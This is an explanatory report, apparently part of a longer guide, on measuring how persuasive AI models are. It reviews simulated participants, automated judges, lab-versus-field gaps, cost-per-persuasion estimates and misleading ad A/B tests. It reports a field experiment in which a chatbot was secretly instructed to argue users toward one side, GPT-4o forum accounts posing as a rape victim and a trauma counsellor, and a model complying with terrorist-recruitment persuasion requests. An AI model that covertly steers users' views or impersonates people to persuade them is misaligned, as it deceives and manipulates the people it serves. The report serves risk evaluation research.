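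Simulated participants can give realistic survey answers without accurately predicting a treatment's effect. Li (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. Realism was only weakly related to the accuracy of the estimated treatment effects, and choosing models or prompts for realism could make the estimates worse. The mismatch between realism and accuracy was larger for behaviour, apparently because the models extrapolated from attitudes. That would be a serious fault in a test of petition signing, because attitude change did not predict petition signing in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

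### Simulating individual changes of mind

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (July 2026), Pohl, Mehta and colleagues compared simulated people with the individuals they were meant to represent. They analysed answers from 391 UK participants about a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. On each topic, participants rated a statement on a five-point scale, read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. Six models then predicted each person's answers from the same comments and the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores.

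For five of the six models, the predicted final ratings were not significantly too high or too low on average, but an average can hide errors in opposite directions. GPT-5-Mini's average was 0.01 points from the human average, while its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. Even the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, had a typical error of 0.64 points. Some errors also cancelled out between topics and between sets of comments, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know the effect of a particular message.

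All six models shared three biases:

- They gave too many neutral answers and, with few exceptions, too few extreme ones.
- They changed their ratings more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. People tended either to stay where they were or to move further.
- They could not predict which comments a person would find convincing. The average rank correlation for each model was between −0.04 and 0.02, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

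People disagreed widely about which comments were convincing, so no single ranking by quality could have matched everyone's. But the models tended to favour the same comments whichever person they were simulating, which suggests they may be poorly suited to testing tailored messages.

The simulations depended on real starting opinions. When the six models had to guess people's first ratings from their other details, all of them got the distribution wrong, and their predictions of the final ratings then differed significantly from people's actual ratings. Removing the demographic and personality details while keeping the real first ratings made no consistent difference. A developer needs to ask real residents what they think of the levy before simulating how they would respond to a message. Even then, good predictions of final ratings are weak evidence of skill, because repeating the first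 rating would be right for everyone whose rating didn't change.

Conversations add another problem, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. After the first exchange, the simulation has to start from its own predicted opinion instead of a real one, so errors can build up. Giving the simulation more personal detail may not solve this. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which "digital twins", models built to imitate particular people, did not reproduce those people's views.

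### Giving simulated people an updating rule

Researchers can specify how a model's beliefs should change instead of letting it improvise a reaction. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues put rules such as Grether's regression into models' instructions and asked the models to judge Old Bailey trials. Large models followed the rules fairly well, but small ones often did not. The team then trained three small models by rewarding them for giving the probability that the rule prescribed. This training reduced their average error by 26.5 per cent when the rule's weights were outside the range used in training.

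That figure measures how closely the models follow a formula, so it can't show that the formula describes people. Cheng and colleagues made one comparison with human decisions, using weights estimated from judges' verdicts in 446 court sessions. The stronger models matched real verdicts roughly 5 to 9 per cent more often when their instructions contained those weights than when they contained descriptions of the judge. To do the same for the levy, the developer would first need to run an experiment on residents to estimate their weights. The method is more useful for checking how a result would change if people gave evidence half or twice its proper weight.

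An explicit rule for updating beliefs may also help with drift. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) scored simulated people on how closely their belief changes during a conversation matched those of real people. Ordinary prompted models scored 64, a simulation that kept a running set of probabilities and updated it after every message scored 81, and a human reference scored 80. Given Li's findings, a developer should still check whether such a simulation predicts the difference between treatment and control groups.

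### Automated judges

An automated judge is a model that scores a message or picks the more persuasive of two. Researchers often check judges against human opinions of the messages. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), for example, compared a judge's choices with those of 288 people who read pairs of arguments and chose the more persuasive one in each. Agreement shows that the judge can predict what people call persuasive. But these opinions are a poor guide to which message changes more minds, so even a judge that predicted them perfectly could be of little use for predicting effects.

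*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, August 2026) used a more demanding comparison. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark replies that change their mind. The researchers collected 3,016 pairs of replies, each with one the poster had marked and one the poster had not. Eight models read the replies separately and judged whether each would change the poster's view.

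The models were wrong about 41 to 46 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models agreed with one another much more than with the posters, so a panel of model judges could unanimously give the wrong answer.

When Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was told to play the poster, it accepted about 80 per cent of the replies. When it was told to judge as an outside observer, it predicted that the poster would accept about 20 per cent. The true figure was 50 per cent. A developer could therefore make the same messages look much more or less persuasive by rewording the judge's instructions.

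The models also responded to different features of the text than people did. Replies that used different vocabulary from the original post were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade the models. A judge with this bias could overrate tailored levy messages, because they often repeat the resident's own words.

These results are compatible with the high correlation that Hewitt and colleagues found, because predicting whether one reply will change one person's mind is harder than predicting an average over hundreds of people. The forum's labels are also imperfect, since nobody randomly assigned the replies and a poster might not credit every reply that had an influence. The models also had no information about the posters beyond what they wrote. A judge that does badly on individual replies could still predict average effects in an experiment, but the developer would have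 to demonstrate that.

Some evaluations use a model as the target of persuasion and count its actions. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one model tries to get another to donate money. A donation shows only that one model can influence another, even though it resembles human behaviour. The test would predict effects on people only if the target model gave money for much the same reasons as people do.

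### Why an attempt to persuade is not a success

The research organisation FAR.AI created the Attempt to Persuade Eval to test whether models will try to persuade people on subjects ranging from harmless opinions to terrorist recruitment. An evaluator instructs the model to argue for one of 600 statements in a conversation with a simulated person, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 out of 100. Another model then judges whether the first model's latest message is an attempt to persuade.

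Kowal and colleagues define an attempt as content with the apparent aim of influencing someone, "regardless of the attempt's success". They left changes in the simulated person's belief out of the results. If a model writes every levy resident the same feeble sentence about buses being nice, its attempt rate is 100 per cent even if nobody's support changes. The suitable check is therefore whether human readers agree that a message is an attempt, and Kowal and colleagues found high agreement. (A judge that counts manipulative cues likewise measures propensity, not efficacy.)

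Measuring willingness separately is useful because researchers can check whether a model agrees to write an appeal to join a terrorist group, but they cannot ethically test how many participants it recruits. In February 2026, Kowal and colleagues reported attempt rates near zero on clearly harmful topics for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. Gemini's rate was about 90 per cent with a low reasoning setting and 25 per cent with a high one, so evaluators need to test the settings that users will have.

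Google's evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro found that it attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but did not find evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues point out that the average odds of belief change had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, with very wide error bars, and think the newer model probably was more persuasive. The data are compatible with either an increase or no change, and the higher attempt rate cannot settle which is correct.

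### Forecasts by practitioners

Campaign professionals write and choose persuasive messages for a living, so a developer might ask them which of a model's messages will work. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) tested how well practitioners make such predictions in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*. They measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a survey experiment with 67,215 observations, then asked 1,524 practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict those effects.

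Practitioners and members of the public both predicted the messages' effects barely better than chance. The public overestimated the effects, but once the researchers allowed for this, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Even highly experienced practitioners and people who described themselves as experts on the issue did no better.

Experts have done better on other tasks. In *Politicizing mask-wearing* (2022), academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than the public did, although all three groups overestimated the effects. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive* (2024) found that practitioners were better at identifying the most successful interventions and academics at identifying the least successful. A panel of both might therefore help discard weak ideas. But the study of 172 messages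 is closest to the levy developer's problem, because it compared ordinary political arguments in text.

It also shows why matching the accuracy of human experts is not enough for an automated forecast. On a task where experts are close to guessing, a model could match them and still be useless. Combining model and human predictions can help. Bickley notes that in the *Nature* study, the two together were more accurate than either alone.

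### Testing a substitute against human experiments

The developer should test a substitute on human experiments whose results had no part in building it, and should fix the judging or simulating model, its instructions and its settings before looking at those results. The experiments should resemble the planned use in population, outcome and type of message, and include unsuccessful messages. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed a complete archive of this kind, with 617 advertisements from 146 campaign experiments, which avoids the bias of including only results someone chose to publish. Holding out whole experiments, preferably unpublished ones, is safer than holding out some participants from each, because the substitute could learn from the remaining participants which messages worked.

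The developer then calculates the rank correlation within each experiment and, separately, the average error in effect size. Suppose five levy messages have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points:

| | Predicted effects | Rank correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 1.0 | 3.0 points |
| Substitute B | 3.1, 2.9, 3.2, 2.8, 3.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 points |

Substitute A is excellent for choosing a message but would badly overstate the risk. Substitute B estimates the typical effect more accurately but can't identify the best message. If A consistently predicts twice the actual effect, the developer can halve its predictions, but should estimate that correction on one set of experiments and check it on another.

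Real experiments measure effects with error, so even a perfect substitute's predictions would not correlate perfectly with the measured effects. If half the variation in measured effects is chance, the highest correlation to expect is about 0.71. To use a substitute to study tailoring, the developer also has to test whether it predicts the difference between tailored and shuffled messages, since a substitute that predicts average effects may not predict this difference.

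Researchers have to repeat the whole test when the judging or simulating model changes. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, gave two models the same forecasting task. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.89, similar to the 0.87 for 119 experts, while GPT-3.5's correlated at 0.07. Pohl and colleagues found that newer models are not always better at this. A provider can also change a model without notice.

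The substitute also needs to be checked again for each new version of the model under test. The new version may use arguments unlike any in the earlier experiments, and a substitute that was accurate for weaker persuaders may miss the improvement that the developer needs to detect. A small human experiment on the new model's messages can show whether the substitute's estimates still relate to human results as they did before.

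### Where substitutes are useful

These substitutes are most defensible for screening messages before a human trial. Suppose the model writes 200 levy messages whose true effects have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the developer can test only 20. If an automated judge's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the true effects, testing its top 20 raises the average effect by about 0.7 points compared with picking at random. With a correlation of 0.19, the gain is only about 0.2 points. A bad judge can make the developer miss stronger messages, but it does not create a false result because the trial still measures the effect on people.

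The developer should add some randomly chosen messages to the trial. If the screened messages do no better than these, the judge isn't helping. The random ones also show how persuasive the model's messages are on average, which the screened ones would probably overstate.

Simulations can also make a human experiment more precise without replacing it. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, study ways to combine the two and to divide a budget between them. In a simple version:

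corrected effect = simulated effect in a large sample + (human effect − simulated effect for the same people)

If the simulation predicts an effect of 8.8 points for the 500 residents in a real experiment, and the measured effect is 5, the simulation's estimate is 3.8 points too high. Subtracting 3.8 from its prediction of 9 points for 20,000 residents gives a corrected estimate of 5.2 points. This correction removes the simulation's average error if the 500 are a random sample of the 20,000. The gain in precision depends on how well the simulation predicts individual answers. It may be small when the developer already has first ratings, which explain much of the variation in the final ones.

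None of these methods can establish that a model is safe, even if simulated people resist its messages or a judge gives them low scores. Such a result can justify testing other messages first, but not cancelling the human trial. An attempt test can support a claim that a model refuses particular requests under the tested conditions.

A good screening tool can also be dangerous. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts might still help someone choose the most damaging from an existing collection, so the developer should also test whether its model will rank harmful messages on request.

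## How much of a laboratory effect survives in ordinary use

In ordinary use, the average effect of a message on everyone the sender targets depends on two quantities:

average effect = share of people who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

A laboratory experiment, which here includes an online survey experiment, pushes the first quantity close to 1 and can also raise the second, because it pays people to set aside time for reading. Velez and colleagues' eight-week field experiment from November 2026 estimates both quantities for an AI chatbot.

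### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive chatbot

The researchers emailed about 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and enrolled 4,423 people as users of a chatbot they had built to resemble commercial assistants. It could search the web, read uploaded files and hold spoken conversations, and people who already used another assistant could bring their preferences with them. After about four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

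- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It was to do this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, in one or two sentences and at most once per conversation.
- For 1,106 people, the chatbot stayed as it was.
- For 632 people, the chatbot also stayed as it was, but the final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

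Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and because a chatbot can plausibly bring it up in everyday conversations about jobs, bills and automation.

In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income, had a short conversation with a chatbot, and answered the questions again. The first two groups talked about autumn. The answers before the conversation measured the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, with the other two groups combined as the control because both had used the same ordinary chatbot until then. The answers afterwards measured the effect of the open conversation.

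Covert persuasion moved attitudes towards the chatbot's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95 per cent interval −0.000 to 0.069), and the open conversation moved them by 0.358 (0.305 to 0.412). The covert effect was significant on the researchers' planned test, which looked only for movement in the intended direction, but would have been borderline on a test for movement in either direction. The covert effect was about a tenth of the open one, but this estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anything from nothing to about a fifth. On support for a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert effect was 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7).

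Both effects come from the same pool of people answering the same questions, so differences between samples cannot explain the gap. Uneven dropout is also unlikely to explain it, because about 81 per cent of each group answered the final survey.

### Two parts of the tenfold gap

The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of the covert group's conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. They made these changes for all three groups, which kept the comparison fair. By the end, 60 per cent of the covert group had seen at least one mention.

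Not every mention favored the side the researchers had assigned. Among people who answered the final survey, those in the covert group were 51 percentage points more likely to have at least one conversation favoring the assigned side. Dividing the average effect by this increase gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations (0.000 to 0.136) among those reached.

| | Effect in standard deviations | Times smaller than the row above |
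|---|---|---|
| One open conversation | 0.358 | |
| Covert persuasion, among those reached | 0.068 | 5.3 |
| Covert persuasion, averaged over everyone assigned | 0.034 | 2.0 |

Low exposure therefore accounts for the smaller part of the gap. Even if the chatbot had reached everyone in the covert group, and the people it missed had responded like those it reached, the effect would have been only about a fifth as large as in the open conversation.

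The calculation depends on two assumptions. The first is that assignment to the covert group did not prevent anyone from having a persuasive conversation they would otherwise have had. This is safe, because fewer than 1 per cent of people with the ordinary chatbot had one. The second is that assignment changed attitudes only through such conversations, which is less certain. Some people saw basic income mentioned without a clear argument for the assigned side. If those mentions also moved them towards that side, 0.068 is too high an estimate of the effect of the conversations that did contain an argument.

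The two groups received different messages, so the factor of five doesn't show that a message loses four-fifths of its power outside a survey. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open chat. Someone planning a household budget might also read a passing remark about basic income and carry on planning, whereas people in the open chat had to state their view and heard replies to it.

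Timing also differed, because people answered the questions minutes after the open conversation but often days or weeks after a covert remark. For the 24 per cent of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening to mention basic income within a day of the final survey, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.14 among those reached. If that figure held for everyone, the factor of five would be roughly 2 for fading multiplied by 2.6 for the weaker message. This is only a rough guide, because nobody randomly assigned people to discuss economics the day before, and the standard error is 0.05.

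The researchers also checked whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They predicted each person's exposure from their conversations before the experiment. The third with the highest predicted exposure had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but the effect was no larger among people with higher predicted exposure.

This test was too weak to show that repetition makes no difference. If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, people one standard deviation higher in predicted exposure would have moved by only about 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations more. The interval for that difference, −0.045 to 0.038, includes a gain of that size.

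A pilot study on the same platform suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. For about a week, researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations more than the balanced one. This effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later and was no longer detectable after nine. The result is not directly comparable with that of the main experiment, because the topic and comparison differ, but it shows that a hidden instruction can persuade when the conversation is about its subject.

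### Earlier comparisons of laboratory and field

Psychologists noticed a similar gap long before chatbots. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), Carl Hovland noted that experiments often changed the opinions of a third to a half of their audience, while a survey during an American election campaign found that only about 5 per cent of voters changed their position. He argued that differences between the studies explained the gap. Experimenters tended to choose issues on which people had no strong commitments, expose every participant to the message and measure opinions soon afterwards. Campaigns involved long-held loyalties and mainly reached people who already agreed with them.

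Comparing different studies leaves open whether the setting or the message caused the gap between laboratory and real-world effects. Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, reduced this problem by matching three national survey experiments on Medicare and immigration with real events on the same subjects at the same time. Information given in the surveys changed people's knowledge and attitudes. Two real government announcements had detectable effects only on people exposed to the message, not on the public as a whole. But those people may have differed from everyone else in ways that also affected their response.

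In *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) removed more of these differences by randomly assigning 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, in equal numbers to a laboratory experiment or a field experiment.

In the laboratory, half the participants read four stories from the local newspaper that were critical of the governor's plans to cut spending and reduce state workers' benefits, and then answered a questionnaire. In the field, half the households received a free Sunday subscription to the same newspaper, including the issues with those stories, and all the households got the questionnaire by post.

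| Opinion | Effect in the laboratory (percentage points) | Effect in the field (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of the governor | −9 | +1 |
| Names the state budget as the most important issue | +10 | 0 |
| Wants cuts in property and business taxes | −13 | −3 |
| Wants state workers to pay towards their retirement | −8 | −1 |

Six of the 17 outcomes changed significantly in the laboratory but not in the field, and one did so only in the field. The larger laboratory effects were mostly on subjects the stories had covered closely. The stories had no effect in either setting on subjects they had not mentioned, such as approval of President Obama.

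Ignoring direction, the laboratory effects were about 3 points larger on average than those in the postal survey. Some of that difference is probably noise, because only 417 people came to the laboratory while 1,135 returned the survey, and estimates from smaller samples tend to be further from zero by chance. Given the published standard errors, the laboratory estimates would have been about 1.4 points larger on average even if there were no true effect in either setting.

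The experiment can't show which feature of the laboratory mattered most. Its participants saw only the chosen stories, knew that researchers were studying them and answered straight away, while the households had whole newspapers they could read or ignore and answered days or weeks later.

### Why effects shrink

The most obvious reason a laboratory effect shrinks in ordinary use is that people pay less attention. Jerit and colleagues point out that people in a laboratory have made an appointment and given their consent, and have little else to look at. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting someone's attention the difficult part. Even residents who open a levy message may take nothing in. If one in ten opens it and half of those only glance at it, a 5-point effect on careful readers averages a quarter of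 a point over the whole mailing list.

People can also avoid political messages in ordinary use, and those who do are not a random sample. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic from late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections. About 0.51 per cent of American conversations with its assistant, Claude, concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent included a request for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics with a chatbot are probably more engaged than average and harder to persuade. Selective exposure further reduces the audience among people who disagree with the message. An experiment that pays a broad sample to discuss politics can therefore overstate both how often such conversations happen and how much they change the people who have them.

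Competing messages do not always weaken an effect. If a leaflet against the levy lowers everyone's support by 4 points, the model's message can still raise support by 5 points, just as it would have without the leaflet. The effect shrinks when the leaflet answers the model's arguments, or when residents have already heard those arguments from several other people.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact had an average effect of zero on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. They found exceptions when campaigns contacted voters long before election day and the effect was measured immediately, or when campaigns put unusual effort into identifying persuadable voters.

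Even people who are made to watch a message may barely change their views on a familiar subject. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small*, ran 59 survey experiments with advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign. Participants had to watch the advertisements, but their ratings of the candidates moved by only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A large laboratory effect on an obscure policy is therefore a poor guide to what the same model could do in a presidential race, even before accounting for people who would never see its messages.

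Senders also have to weaken a message to get it delivered. A nine-minute conversation about a levy might have to be cut to a text message or a remark in a chat about commuting. This can change which messages work best. Velez and colleagues found that arguments for a basic income were easier to work into ordinary conversations than arguments against it. People who received the instruction in favour averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned basic income, compared with 1.8 for those who received the instruction against.

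The covert effect was 0.057 standard deviations among opponents who heard the case for basic income, and 0.022 among supporters who heard the case against it. In the open conversation, the effect was larger among supporters (0.42) than among opponents (0.22). The covert estimates are too imprecise to establish which group was affected more, but a developer who looked only at the open conversation could focus on the wrong group.

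Publication bias inflates published laboratory estimates. Suppose a levy message has a true effect of 1 point, many teams test it with a standard error of 2 points each, and journals accept only significant results in its favour. An estimate has to exceed 3.9 points to be significant, so the published estimates will average about 4.8. If the message then has a 1-point effect when a town uses it, the apparent loss of 3.8 points is due to publication bias.

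DellaVigna and Linos (2022) found this pattern in *RCTs to Scale*, a study of nudges, which are small changes in how people encounter a choice, such as a reworded reminder letter. Nudges in academic journals increased take-up by 8.7 percentage points on average, compared with 1.4 points in 126 trials, covering 23 million people, by two American organisations that run nudges for governments. They attributed about 70 per cent of the gap to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Selective publication cannot explain the gap in the chatbot experiment, because both of its effects come from one preregistered study.

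### The price of an audience

Someone planning a campaign would want to know what each change of mind costs. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, built their estimate on the political scientist John Zaller's account of persuasion, in which people must first receive a message and then accept it:

cost per person persuaded = cost of reaching one person ÷ chance that reaching them changes their position

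Two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people measured acceptance. In the first, on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a Claude chatbot moved attitudes by 0.363 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher moved them by 0.349. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.206 and 0.196. The second experiment compared a newer Claude model with real campaign advertisements on three issues and again found no advantage for the chatbot.

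The researchers also measured the cost of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. About $200 of advertising on Meta's platforms produced 55 conversations, at $3.68 each including the cost of running the model. Offering people $1 to chat lowered this to $2.64, and hiring them through Prolific cost $2.39. Based on the first experiment, the researchers assumed that each conversation had a 5 per cent chance of persuading someone in the long run, which gives costs of $74, $53 and $48 per person persuaded, respectively.

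For comparison, they estimated a cost of $100 for YouTube advertisements that viewers cannot skip, assuming a price of 5 cents per viewing and an effect only 1 per cent as large as in the survey. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a survey effect such an advertisement would keep in the real world, and 1 per cent was the lowest answer. The median was 14 per cent and the highest was 60.

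The chatbot's apparent advantage depends on applying the lowest of these answers to advertisements while assuming that chatbots keep their full measured effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this may favour the chatbot. With the median answer, advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded. They are cheaper than every chatbot option if they keep more than about 2 per cent of their survey effect. Applying the median reduction to chatbots as well would raise their cost to between $340 and $530 per person persuaded.

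The wide range of the experts' estimates is a reason for caution when converting a laboratory effect into a real-world one. Applied to the 5-point levy effect, their estimates give a real-world effect of 0.05 to 3 points, with a median of 0.7. The experts were also judging video advertisements, not AI messages.

The small number of people willing to talk to a chatbot also limits its effect. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering payment, 73 (fewer than 1 in 100) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Models have become more persuasive since then, and in March 2026 Chen and colleagues found that newer ones outperformed campaign advertisements in surveys. Doubling a chatbot's persuasiveness halves the cost per person persuaded but does not make people more likely to start a conversation with it.

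### The debate over missing persuasion

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm elections and in foreign influence operations, and found almost none. If AI were as persuasive in ordinary use as in experiments, such effects might be visible by now.

In the most informative example, a campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 per cent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three in every thousand targeted voters. These figures measure reach directly, but they come from one campaign and do not show whether the people who replied changed their minds.

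The election results are weaker evidence. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI persuasion would have helped Republicans beat their polls, whereas polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But nobody knows what the results would have been without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error could easily hide a one-point effect. An AI-generated advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections, so its failure is weak evidence of how persuasive a conversation would be.

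On influence operations, Tadepalli cites OpenAI's first report on misuse of its models. None of the five operations in the report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread. The report could include only operations that OpenAI had caught, so it may have missed more skilful ones. Such evidence makes it unlikely that AI is moving whole electorates by 20 points, but it cannot rule out a shift of 1 point.

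Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives the apparent lack of real-world impact more weight than the experiments, and judges current AI to be better at persuasion than the median person but worse than the median professional. That judgement covers a much wider set of skills than the experiments tested, including building relationships and capturing attention, so it is compatible with the finding that AI beats professional canvassers once a conversation has begun.

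### Why laboratory results could be too low

Some features of real assistants, such as familiarity, could make them more persuasive than a chatbot in a survey. Average trust in the chatbot built by Velez and colleagues rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the four weeks before the experiment. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people also felt closer to a chatbot after repeated contact, with or without personal information.

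It is less clear whether this makes people easier to persuade. The covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the chatbot beforehand and 0.021 among the rest, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Many people have used a commercial assistant for years, and four weeks may be too short to show the effect of trust built over that long.

Repetition and memory also had little opportunity to strengthen the effect, because people who had any persuasive conversations averaged fewer than three in eight weeks. An assistant that returned to the subject every few days might renew an effect before it faded. With a long record of someone's life, it could wait until they were worried about losing their job before bringing up basic income. The experiment did not directly test either possibility, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was building up.

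A commercial developer could also train its assistant to persuade, whereas Velez and colleagues changed only the instructions and kept those restrained. Their system deleted a reply's closing paragraph before the user saw it if a second model judged the paragraph's remark about basic income to be forced. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive information, which may have made them more wary.

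Linch argues that ethical limits make experiments underestimate how persuasive models can be. OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached the 98th percentile at changing users' minds. Some accounts posed as people such as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, which an ordinary experiment would not allow.

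The two percentiles measure different things, since one comes from ratings of arguments and the other from what forum users did. The forum's users had also come to have their views challenged, so the result does not show how persuasive the accounts would be to other people. Still, the result shows that a field test can produce a stronger effect than a controlled one when the model is free to lie.

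A company that pushed harder would risk its users noticing. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the covert group felt more strongly than those with the ordinary chatbot that it was biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by 0.11 each. The open conversation increased the sense of being persuaded much more, by 1.55 standard deviations. However, the covert group did not send detectably fewer messages during the eight weeks, so the only evidence that persuasion drives users away is what they said they would do. Participants were also paid for their conversations, which gave them a reason to stay.

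The choice of issue probably works in the opposite direction. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, where people hold firmer views and hear more from both sides.

A small effect can still matter if an assistant has enough users. Suppose every voter in a state uses the same assistant, and it shifts those who disagree with it by the estimated 1 percentage point. If half the voters initially disagree, overall support for the assistant's side rises by half a point and the gap between the two sides changes by 1 point, which is enough to reverse only a very close vote. The interval around the 1-point estimate includes both no effect and a shift more than three times as large.

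## Running a valid test in the field

Before a full release, a developer can test a new model's messages in ordinary life by sending them to a limited number of people and seeing how they respond. Social media platforms have an audience, a tool that divides it between two versions of an advertisement, and a count of who clicked, so buying advertisements there seems the quickest way to run the test. But these tools are designed to help advertisers spend money well, and they often show the two versions to different kinds of people.

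### Why advertising tests mislead

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reports three Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.7 million people. The researchers inferred personality from the pages people had liked. Liking "Stargate", for example, marked someone as an introvert. In the largest campaign, for a British beauty retailer, women who saw an advertisement that matched their personality were 1.54 times as likely to buy something as women who saw a mismatched one. The matched advertisements led to about 15 purchases per 100,000 women reached, compared with 10 for the mismatched ones. Matching made no difference to clicks.

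Eckles, Gordon and Johnson argued in a reply, *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* (2018), that the difference might come from the audience instead of the message. Facebook's software predicts who will respond to each advertisement and is more likely to show it to them, so the people who see it aren't a random selection of those the advertiser asked for.

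Delivery was also uneven in the second campaign, for a crossword app. Among people low in openness to experience, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926. All of the advantage of matching in app installations came from this audience. Nothing in the design prevented the two versions from reaching different kinds of people, though the unequal numbers do not prove that they did. Matz and colleagues adjusted for age, but this cannot correct for differences in traits that only Facebook has data on.

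Researchers call this problem divergent delivery. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the platform randomly decides which advertisement each user is eligible to see, but its algorithm then picks which eligible users actually see it. Eligibility is random and exposure is not. Suppose the levy developer tests one advertisement about hospital trips and another about the new timetable:

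| | Hospital trips | Timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Bus users who click | 5% | 6% |
| Drivers who click | 1% | 2% |
| Bus users as a share of viewers | 80% | 30% |
| All viewers who click | 4.2% | 3.2% |

The timetable advertisement does better than the hospital one with both bus users and drivers, but the hospital one does better overall because the platform showed it mostly to bus users.

Braun and Schwartz found divergent delivery in their test of recruitment advertisements for the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2 per cent of viewers of the advertisements featuring a domestic violence officer and 47.4 per cent of viewers of those featuring a male patrol officer. They could detect this only because Facebook reports viewers' gender. Reweighting the results by gender would not remove differences in the many characteristics Facebook does not report.

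Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) had access to those characteristics because four of the five work for Meta, which owns Facebook. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, they compared the audiences in 181,890 of the platform's A/B tests, which set one advertisement against another. In 22 per cent of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

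The figure was only 0.16 per cent in 3,204 of Meta's Lift tests, which compare people eligible for a campaign with a random group from whom Meta withholds it. A Lift test can therefore show whether a levy campaign affected the audience Meta chose for it. One version uses short surveys on the platform, so it can measure opinions as well as clicks. But running one Lift test for tailored advertisements and another for generic ones does not isolate the effect of tailoring because, as Braun and Schwartz point out, each result applies to a different audience.

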